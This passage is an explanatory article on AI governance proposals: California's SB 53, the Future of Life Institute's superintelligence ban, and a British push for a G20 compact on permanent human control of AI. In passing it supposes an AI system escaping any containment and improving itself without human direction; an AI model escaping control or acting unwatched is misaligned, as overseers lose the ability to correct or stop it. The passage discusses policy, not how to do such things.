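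Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published framework can face a fine. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", so proof of safety would not be enough if the public still objected.

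Of these proposals, this one goes furthest in restricting systems before it is known what they can learn, because it applies to development itself. Keeping the system in a sealed laboratory would not satisfy it, because if a system can escape any containment that people build, letting it explore inside it is already a form of release.

Critics can object that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building one. The signatories can reply that researchers could meanwhile study weaker systems, prove results about restricted designs, and improve containment. Researchers have already learned much about hidden weaknesses from KataGo, a safe, narrow system that plays Go. But evidence from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, just as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest cyber range did not predict its successor's results.

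The conditions are also vague. The statement doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus, or who would measure it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, has said that it isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers consider a serious threat. On that reading, developers would have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of airliners and new drugs do. The comparison is good in principle, but the statement doesn't set a numerical safety target like the one aviation regulators use.

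### A limit with no end date

On November 30, 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

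Unlike the superintelligence statement, Burnham's principle has no condition for lifting it, so no amount of simulation would justify removing a system from human control. The principle restricts systems from the start, but only loosely, since a system could learn a great deal and act alone much of the time while people kept the power to stop it.

How much the compact restricts depends on what "control" means. If a person had to approve every action, the F-16 system that saved an unconscious pilot could not have acted. If people only need to be able to withdraw a system's authority, the F-16 system qualifies, because pilots can switch it off. But that definition might also allow an agent that nobody had watched for months. The compact's negotiators will have to choose between these meanings. Burnham has indicated that agreeing international principles should come before a British AI law.
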